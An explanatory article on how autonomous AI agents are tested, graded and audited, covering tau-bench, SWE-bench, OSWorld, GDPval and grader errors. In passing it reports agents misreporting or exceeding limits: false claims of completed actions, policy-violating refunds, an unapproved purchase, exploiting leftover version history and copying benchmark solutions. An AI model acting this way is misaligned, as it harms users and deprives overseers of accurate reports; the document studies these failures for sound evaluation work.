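# How the accuracy and auditability of autonomous AI agents are measured

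## How an AI agent is tested and what record the test leaves

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal. It can run commands, open web pages, or look up and change entries in a company's database, and it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out research. Before handing over such work, they measure how often the agent gets it right by setting it tasks under controlled conditions and marking the results. The test also leaves a record of what the agent did. Many scores don't depend on that record, but anyone who later has to find out why a customer got the wrong refund, or whether somebody approved it, will have little other evidence.

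Tests of AI agents are recent. Early language models only produced text, and researchers tested them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. The tasks were questions about facts and reasoning. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of tool use, gives MMLU and HELM as examples. In 2023 and 2024 researchers released benchmarks in which the model had to act. In WebArena the agent runs errands on working copies of websites, in SWE-bench it repairs real software, in GAIA it answers questions that require browsing and other tools, and in OSWorld it operates a whole desktop computer. In Tau-bench, which Sierra released in June 2024, it handles customer service. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of research on agents, describes the same shift, and its examples also include simulated cooking and laboratory work against the clock.

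### The parts of a test

The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text but cannot by itself carry out an action such as issuing a refund. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the surrounding software, which lists the available tools, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Those calls take effect in an *environment*, a real or simulated computer system such as a booking database. A *task* consists of a starting situation, a request and criteria for success. A *run* (many papers say "trial") is one attempt by one agent at one task, and the *grader* is the program, person or model that decides whether the run succeeded. The *success rate* is the share of runs that succeed.

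A score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness under a particular grader, and changing the setup can matter more than changing the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the answer key listed 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and in a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so it is unknown how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness.

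The *transcript*, also called a "trace" or "trajectory", is the step-by-step content of a run, including messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their outputs. The *log* is the stored record, which contains the transcript along with details such as times, software versions and the identities of the people and programs involved. The result is separate from both. As Anthropic points out, an agent can finish by writing "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

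### A refund from start to finish

Suppose an airline tests a customer-service agent before letting it deal with passengers. This hypothetical test has much the same form as tau-bench's airline tasks, in which a second language model plays the customer and the agent has a written company policy and a set of tools. The airline has cancelled a flight, and the passenger wants the $412 fare back. The policy grants a full refund to the original payment card but requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $300 before it is paid. The environment is a copy of the booking database and a tool that sends approval requests to a stand-in supervisor.

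| Step | What the agent does | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the passenger's request | The message, the time, a run number, the versions of the model and harness |
| 2 | Opens the refund policy | The tool call and the policy text that came back |
| 3 | Looks up the booking | The query and the entry: flight cancelled, $412 paid, card ending 7730 |
| 4 | Asks the supervisor for approval | The request, the reply "approved", the supervisor's identity, the time |
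| 5 | Issues the refund | The call, with its amount, card and booking number, and a confirmation |
| 6 | Tells the passenger | The closing message |

The most common type of grader then scores the run without using most of this record. It compares the database with the state that the task's author specified as correct: $412 refunded to the card ending 7730, the booking closed, and nothing else changed. Tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, also checks what the agent told the customer at the end. The run scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

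Only step 5 changed the database. *SABER* (2025) separates state-changing steps like this one from steps that gather information, and finds that departures in the state-changing steps are what predict failure on tau-bench. Across three models, each additional departure of this kind cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% on airline tasks and by 87 to 96% on retail tasks. Part of that result comes from the grading, since a grader that compares databases can hardly penalise a lookup, which leaves the database unchanged. The result still explains why steps 2 to 4 could have gone quite differently without changing the score.

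To check those steps, a test designer can add graders that read the transcript. In Anthropic's hypothetical refund task, graders check that the refund went through and that the agent made three required tool calls: to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, and send a confirmation. A language model also judges whether the agent explained itself clearly.

### Accuracy, reliability and auditability

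An agent is accurate if it gave the passenger the right refund, reliable if it would give the next passenger the right refund too, and auditable if an outsider could later prove what happened. It can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

If the agent skips step 4 in the same run, it reads the policy and refunds $412 to the right card without the supervisor's approval. The database still matches the answer key, so the run scores 1 even though the agent broke the airline's rule. If the log always records approvals, an auditor can demonstrate the violation from the missing entry, but if the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell this run from one in which the supervisor agreed.

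*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines three possible results of checking a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. One missing field makes every rule that depends on it undecidable, however many events the log contains. Auditability is therefore a property of the system and its records, separate from whether the agent follows the rules. An agent's violations can be fully logged, and the owner of a compliant agent may have no way to show that it complied.

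According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor must be able to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context is easy to lose. For example, a log that shows only the final refund would omit an earlier attempt that a policy check had blocked, which may be what the auditor needs to know about. A log that lets the auditor answer all five questions is an *audit trail*, and it needs both the right fields and protection against later alteration. Nian and colleagues reserve the word "accountability" for the goal that auditability serves, which is deciding whether the system complied and who must answer for it if it did not.

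Agents often break the rules in runs graded as successes, at least with models from 2025. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that tau-bench had graded as correct. They kept a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it accurately, done what it claimed to have done, reported data faithfully, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed this stricter test, as did 78% of Mistral-Large-3's on airline tasks. A language model made the judgements, but the researchers checked all 131 rejected airline runs by hand and agreed with roughly 94 to 95% of the rejections.

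The range combines faults of very different severity, because a misquoted rule disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. Forbidden actions made up about a third of GPT-5's airline violations. Others were misstatements, or cases where the agent promised to act once the customer confirmed but then never made the tool call.

Some violations are milder still. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run on tau²-bench in which a passenger with seven reservations asked for help with bookings made by mistake. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancelled the right two and scored 1.0. AgentPex, the researchers' own checking tool, gave the run 85 out of 100. Four times the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It also never reopened the bookings to confirm the cancellations, a check that the airline's rules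 did not require but that AgentPex had inferred as part of a sensible plan. Few airlines would mind these lapses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for measuring more than average success with incidents that include a more serious one, in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase that a real user had not approved.

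Agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 70% of its runs. It might handle every card payment correctly and fail on every booking paid for with vouchers, in which case the airline can send voucher bookings to its staff. Or its failures might follow no pattern, and then nobody knows which refunds to check. This is why some benchmarks also report pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs at a task succeed.

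Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, phrases as practical questions. Consistency is whether the same request leads to the same outcome by a similar path. Robustness is whether the agent still performs well when a request is reworded ("I want my money back" instead of "please refund me") or a database times out. Predictability is whether the agent is right when it is confident. Safety covers both how likely a violation is and how much damage it does, because failures can range from a clumsy apology to putting $412 on a stranger's card.

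An agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect consistency score on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser's team runs, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has risen much faster than reliability. The newest models break rules less often, but incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation. How much unreliability matters depends on who checks the work. A programmer reviewing an assistant's code can tolerate a 10% failure rate, but an airline whose agent pays refunds unsupervised probably can't if the failures are unpredictable.

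### Why agents are harder to mark than exam answers

An agent can handle a refund correctly in many ways. It may read the booking before the policy, or ask the passenger for a detail it could have looked up. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a flight-booking task on tau²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. But as the findings on rule-breaking successes show, a grader that checks only the result misses a skipped approval. A sensible compromise is to require only the few steps that the rules demand.

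Agents can also change the systems they work on, for example by issuing a wrong refund, so testers use copies of those systems and need a fresh copy for every run. Leftovers from earlier runs can distort the score. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history that previous runs had left behind.

Runs are also long, and mistakes carry forward. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a run took about 23 turns, counting messages and tool calls. If each turn had a 98% chance of going right and the agent never recovered from a mistake, about 63% of such runs would succeed. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because agents do recover from some mistakes. Long runs also cost money. GPT-5 needed almost two and a half minutes and 67,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for an average airline task. Four runs at each of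 50 tasks would take more than 13 million tokens for one model in one small domain.

Testers repeat tasks because chance affects every run. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, ran each task three times. On airline tasks, Claude Fable 5 led with 90.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.7% (with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between repetitions), Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0% (4.0 points) and the open model Qwen3.5-397B 83.3% (6.4 points), so those three are too close to rank reliably. The agent doesn't cause all of the variation. On retail tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 failed 63 runs, and a language model that reviewed them attributed 36 of the failures to the simulated customer and only 23 to the agent.

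Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Princeton University removed 24 of tau-bench's 50 original airline tasks because they had faulty keys, unclear descriptions or impossible dates, according to its *Benchmark* page for those tasks. Some had keys that required cancelling a flight against the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Maintainers have since revised tau-bench, but Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid. In some, the customer's instructions do not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the one in the key.

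## Tasks whose result a program can check

The cheapest way to grade an agent's work is to have a program do it. Someone must first define in code what counts as finished. Most automatic graders either run tests on software the agent wrote or compare the final state of the system it worked on with the expected state.

### Running tests on the agent's code

The tasks in *SWE-bench* (2023) come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user describes a fault or a missing feature in an "issue", and a developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change that often includes new tests. The benchmark contains 2,294 such pairs from 12 open-source Python projects.

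One pair concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the labels with which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. Where the code read `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this task as an example and explains how the grading works:

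1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the developers fixed it. It does not see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code.
3. The grader runs two sets of tests on the edited code. One set fails on the old code and passes once somebody has fixed the issue. The other passes both before and after the fix, so a failure there means that the agent has broken something else.
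4. The run succeeds only if every test in both sets passes.

In the pyreverse example, step 3 can reject a working fix. The developers' own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but calls its function something else, the test file stops with an import error and the agent's fix is marked as a failure.

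### Comparing the final state with the required one

A customer-service agent produces no code to test, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks the database. Each task specifies the required final state, as in the refund example. For the passenger with seven reservations, the two mistaken bookings must be cancelled and the other five left unchanged. The run fails if the agent cancels only one booking or cancels a third booking.

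In the telecom tasks of tau²-bench, both the agent and the simulated customer can change the system. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares this to technical support, where the person on the phone has to do some of the work. The final state therefore depends partly on whether the agent gave instructions that the customer could follow.

*OSWorld* (2024) applies the same idea to a desktop computer. Each of its 369 tasks has one script that sets up the computer and another that evaluates the result. In one browser task, the user wants to delete the tracking data that Amazon has saved. After the agent finishes, the evaluation script checks whether the browser still has any cookies that belong to Amazon. This check is narrower than tau-bench's comparison of whole databases, which penalises an unwanted change anywhere. A script of this kind catches only what its author thought to look for. An agent that deleted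 every cookie, logging the user out of other sites, would pass a check on Amazon's cookies alone.

Terminal-Bench mixes the two designs. Agents type commands to do jobs ranging from compiling software to training models. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment), tests and a reference solution. The reference solution helps check the tests, because if it fails them, something is wrong with the tests. The tests can inspect whatever the agent leaves behind. The Terminal-Bench team says that in version 3.0 this includes database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings and music scores.

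Version 3.0 also moved the grader into its own container. When a run ends, the harness copies out the agent's files, stores them and passes them to the second container, where the tests run, so the agent can't reach the tests to tamper with them. Because the harness keeps the files, the maintainers can regrade old runs after correcting a test, without paying for new ones.

### Current scores

In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of tau-bench's tasks, and its chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%. Both sets of results are now out of date.

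Most recent scores come from tables that developers publish when they launch a model. R&D World (2026) collected the scores for June, and GMagazine reported those of Anthropic's next models, released around the start of September. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a result on OSWorld's successor.

| Benchmark | Recent high score | Model and known settings | Date (2026) | Reported by |
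|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | June | R&D World |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Franzen |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, "Xhigh" effort | November | Franzen |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5 | June | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | GMagazine |
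| OSWorld-Verified | 85.4% | Claude Mythos Preview | June | R&D World |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI |
| J-tau, airline tasks | 90.7% | Claude Fable 5 | October | Yano and colleagues |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI selected in 2024, are close to the maximum. Scores on OSWorld-Verified seem to have leveled off, with Mythos 5 scoring 85.0% in June, slightly below its predecessor. A score of 90.7% on J-tau is close to the highest an agent could get without cheating, given the share of invalid tasks that Yano and colleagues found.

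Terminal-Bench 2.1 still left some room for higher scores in mid-2026, but it no longer separated models well. The Terminal-Bench team, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, measured Fable 5 at 83.8% and Opus 4.8 at 78.9%. On the harder tasks of version 3.0, the same two agents scored 33.8% and 21.1%, which widened the gap from 4.9 points to 12.7. Terminal-Bench-Science, an offshoot for scientific work, started with 70 tasks and a best score of 30.0%, by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 soon reached 52.6%, according to GMagazine.

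Later benchmarks in the tau family require more work per task. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026) adds simulated customers who behave emotionally. It spans 10 domains and has 173 tools, compared with 28 tools in the original tau-bench. A correct solution takes 6.5 tool calls on average, up from 3.0. Its conversations can run to 164 turns.

FrontierCode and FrontierSWE now serve the purpose that SWE-bench did, though FrontierCode aims for a stricter standard by testing whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project. Franzen reports scores of 42.8% on FrontierCode and 65.5% on FrontierSWE for GPT-6 Astra, and 41.1% and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison isn't quite even, because on FrontierCode Fable ran at "Xhigh" effort and Carbon at "Medium". More effort doesn't always raise scores, since Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than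 at Xhigh.

These scores also depend on the test setup and the model's safeguards. The 82.7% for Opus 4.8 in the June table for Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from a harness called mini-SWE-agent, according to Agentpedia, while the 78.9% came from Claude Code. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms for the latest pair, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, five points below Mythos 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports an independent test on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which two other Claude models took over where Fable refused. The score was 85.0%, or 79.0% if the assisted tasks count as failures.

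OSWorld 2.0 scores from different companies may not be comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. GMagazine lists Fable 5.1 at 41.7% under "strict" scoring, 31 points below Astra. The two models are only about two points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where The Next Web (2026) gives Astra 57.9%. The OSWorld gap could reflect a real difference in how well they operate a computer, but it seems more likely that the two companies counted partial successes differently.

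### Where the graders go wrong

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove bad tasks from the original benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The review still missed many bad tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

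The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% the tests required details of one particular solution, as in the pyreverse task. In another 18.8% they checked for things that the agent had not been asked to do. In one such task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description reports that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault in the description but failed the tests for the others, which it did not mention.

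The auditors looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They found about 82 faulty tasks, which means at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The record was 80.9% when the audit came out, so there seemed to be little room left for improvement.

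Four months later Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. It failed only 22 or 23 tasks per run, so it must have passed about 60 of those the engineers had judged nearly impossible. The engineers may have been too pessimistic, or newer models may be better at guessing what hidden tests require. The models may also have seen the answers in training, and OpenAI found signs of this in every model it tested. Whichever explanation is right, the rise in scores from the low 80s to the mid-90s is poor evidence that models have become better at programming. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

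OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*. A day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on a check of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. In one task, users should have been able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time.

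Another task from the same audit can't be passed with correct code. It involves Flipt, a program in which a rule can require that a value "is not one of" a list. A bug made this rule work like "is one of", and the benchmark copied tests from before the developers fixed it. For the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the correct result is "true", but the test passes only if Flipt returns "false".

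OpenAI's own audit followed on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that this process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. By then scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test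 is broken*.

OpenAI's two reviews differed most on tests that are too easy. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, but in only 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Such faults are easy to overlook because a wrong solution that passes looks like a right one. The audit of SWE-bench Verified could hardly have found them, since it started from tasks that o3 was failing.

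To find wrong solutions that passed a benchmark's tests, somebody has to test the passing solutions again. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests designed to expose solutions that were only superficially right, and found that about one in five of the patches SWE-bench had accepted were wrong. In 46% of these, the logic was mistaken but happened to work on the original tests. Another 29% fixed the main case but missed related parts of the code, and the rest mixed up data types or mishandled extreme and empty inputs. Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 64.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, about the same share as in SWE-bench Verified, even though the best agent scored 33 points lower on Pro.

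Graders that compare states have the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that tau-bench counted empty responses as successes. This can happen whenever the right outcome is no change to the database. For example, if an airline's policy forbids the refund a customer wants, the database should stay as it was, so an agent that does nothing passes just as one that refuses the refund does.

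Zhu and colleagues found that faults in tasks and grading can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an overestimated success rate can be twice the true one. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, guidelines based on known faults, a survey of good practice and their own experience building benchmarks. They applied it to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes, and cut that benchmark's overestimate by 33%.

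### Correcting a score for grader errors

If auditors know how often a grader errs in each direction, they can estimate the true success rate. Let *q* be the share of runs in which the agent really did the task, *a* the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and *b* the share of wrong work that it accepts. Then

observed success rate = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*

Take 1,000 runs with *q* = 0.60, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.20. The agent does the task correctly 600 times, and the grader passes 570 of these. It also passes 80 of the 400 failures. The benchmark reports 650 successes, or 65%, and about 12% of them (80 out of 650) are false. Solving for *q* gives the correction:

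*q* = (observed success rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here that is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75, which returns 0.60.

The divisor also shows how much the errors shrink the differences between agents. With these error rates, a real difference of 10 points appears as 7.5. The errors raise the scores of agents whose true success rate is below 80% and lower the scores of those above it, so an agent that really succeeds 95% of the time scores about 91%. Running the benchmark more often won't fix this, because a test that checks for the wrong answer does so on every run.

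The one-in-five result from SWE-ABS is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 12% in the example, not to *b*. Suppose a benchmark shows 80%, a fifth of the passes are false, and the grader never rejects correct work. The agent then solved 64% of the tasks and failed 36%. The grader accepted 16 of those 36 points, so *b*, the share of wrong patches it accepted, is about 44%.

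This kind of correction depends on error rates that can differ between agents. The pyreverse tests, for example, reject correct work from an agent that picks its own function name, but not from one that has already seen the expected name. Error rates that auditors measured with an older model may therefore be wrong for a newer one.

### Repairing a benchmark in use

Instead of correcting scores, maintainers can repair the tasks, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers now do continuously. For version 4.0, they removed 8 of the 74 tasks: two had become too easy, two were tasks that models refused to do, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems. They also repaired 19 tasks and gave agents a uniform eight-hour limit so that fewer runs would fail only because they ran out of time.

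Testers can tell from the version number what to do with older results. If the first part changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or conditions have changed and testers must run the agents again. If the second part changes, only the grader has changed, so testers can regrade the stored work. If the third part changes, the old scores remain valid.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all scored higher on version 4.0 than on version 3.0. Sol and Fable 5 were nearly tied on version 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%, but on version 4.0 Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0%, according to figures that Vellum compiled. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 43.5% for Opus 5 on version 3.0, and the model scored 52.3% on version 4.0. Easier conditions and repaired tasks probably account for much of the gain, though the run settings may also have differed. A buyer who compared Sol's score on one version with Fable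 5's on the other could find either model ahead, depending on which model's score came from version 4.0.

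## Professional work graded by experts, rubrics and other models

Much professional work has no single correct answer. Two architects can draw different plans for the same bathroom that both satisfy the client, so a program that compares an agent's plan with either one would reject good work. Testers have instead asked experts whether the agent's work is better than a professional's, and asked evaluators whether a paying client would accept it. They have also written lists of requirements, called rubrics, and had a language model check the work against each item.

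### Blind comparison with a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 computer-based occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including nurses, lawyers and journalists, wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done on the job. OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the product that the professional made in response. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

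Another expert in the same occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranks the products. One comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI collected three products per model for each public task and had three experts grade each one. The experts don't have to settle their disagreements, and all nine comparisons for a task count towards the model's win rate, so a product that only one expert in three prefers still earns some credit.

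The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because an expert who knew the models' writing habits could guess which product came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with experts rating its product as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and at following instructions. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost their comparisons, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in about 23% they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

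Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional saves by trying GPT-5 first. A professional needs 404 minutes for an average public task. Getting a version from GPT-5 takes four or five minutes, and checking it takes 109. GPT-5's win rate in this calculation was 39%, so the professional does the job from scratch in the other 61% of cases, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without help, even though GPT-5 alone is 90 times faster.

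In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). Later figures come from other companies' own runs of the public tasks and don't continue OpenAI's series. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% in November, but it gives no evidence that experts in each occupation graded the work. Mercor, which recruits experts and sells training data to AI developers, also commissioned 132 additional tasks. The same model scored 75.8% on these, so either they are harder or models have become unusually good at the public ones.

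Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on its own adaptation of GDPval in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early.

### Acceptance by a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Only 10 of the projects are public. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5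 hours.

Three evaluators independently review all of this alongside the agent's product, knowing which product is the freelancer's. Each decides whether the agent's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first, but found that a product could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

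The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of consistency because nearly every product failed in the first round. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of products at random would also agree about 95% of the time. A separate exercise gives better evidence. When evaluators compared the products of two agents, they picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, compared with about 22% if they had chosen at random among the two agents and a tie.

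An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of 20. That is enough time to notice an empty file or a video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, but it may be too little to judge work that is nearly good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the newest results, which are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July but reports 16.1% for Fable 5.

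Some of the increase probably comes from the harness. The new models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor where needed. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Even with this help, the three Fable 5 products the Center for AI Safety shows as examples would all have been rejected. One, a model of an engagement ring, looked good at first glance but had crudely rounded prongs.

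### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, in results only a few months apart. There was also a large gap in 2025, when GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

Project length alone can't explain much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, although the average freelance project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Models do win less often on longer GDPval tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or even rise slightly with the time a person needed, according to the Center for AI Safety. Current models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick work for a skilled person, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

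The type of output probably matters more. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval concentrates on work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. It does include some video and engineering drawings, but the Remote Labor Index has far more work that an agent can check only by watching, listening to or operating it. In the index's first round, 17.6% of the agents' products had corrupted or unusable files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality, with some products having more than one of these problems. Failing to inspect the result also lowers scores on GDPval. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and look at them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 points.

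A freelance project is also a larger unit of work than a GDPval request. The GDPval request explains where to find the data and how to format the result, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length on average. A freelance project may require a floor plan, a 3D model and several renderings that all show the same room, and one bad file can lose the client. In 14.8% of the first-round products, the files were inconsistent. For example, a house might look different from one view to the next.

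The pass standards also differ, but they seem a weaker explanation for the gap. A GDPval product can win because the professional's version was poor, whereas a client may reject the better of two bad products. But GDPval also counts a usable product as a loss if the professional's was better. GPT-5's work lost 61% of the time, and only 29% of that losing work was bad or worse, so about 82% of its work would have passed if experts had only asked whether it was fit for use. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than that, because the work must also satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Still, moving GDPval closer to a client's standard could well have widened the gap.

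### A rubric for each task

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. To build the test environments, teams of experienced professionals spent five to ten days acting out a project, with one member playing the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and documents they produced became the agent's environment. The benchmark has 33 of these "worlds", which contain 166 files each on average. The original version has 480 tasks set in them, divided equally among the three professions. In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a separate financial file.

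Most of the tasks ask for a written message, and only 58 ask for a new or edited file. They take less time than GDPval's. Other experts did 96 of them from scratch and took an average of 1.37 hours per task. This check also found small faults in the wording, rubric or labels of 10% of those 96 tasks, and Mercor then looked for the same faults in the rest.

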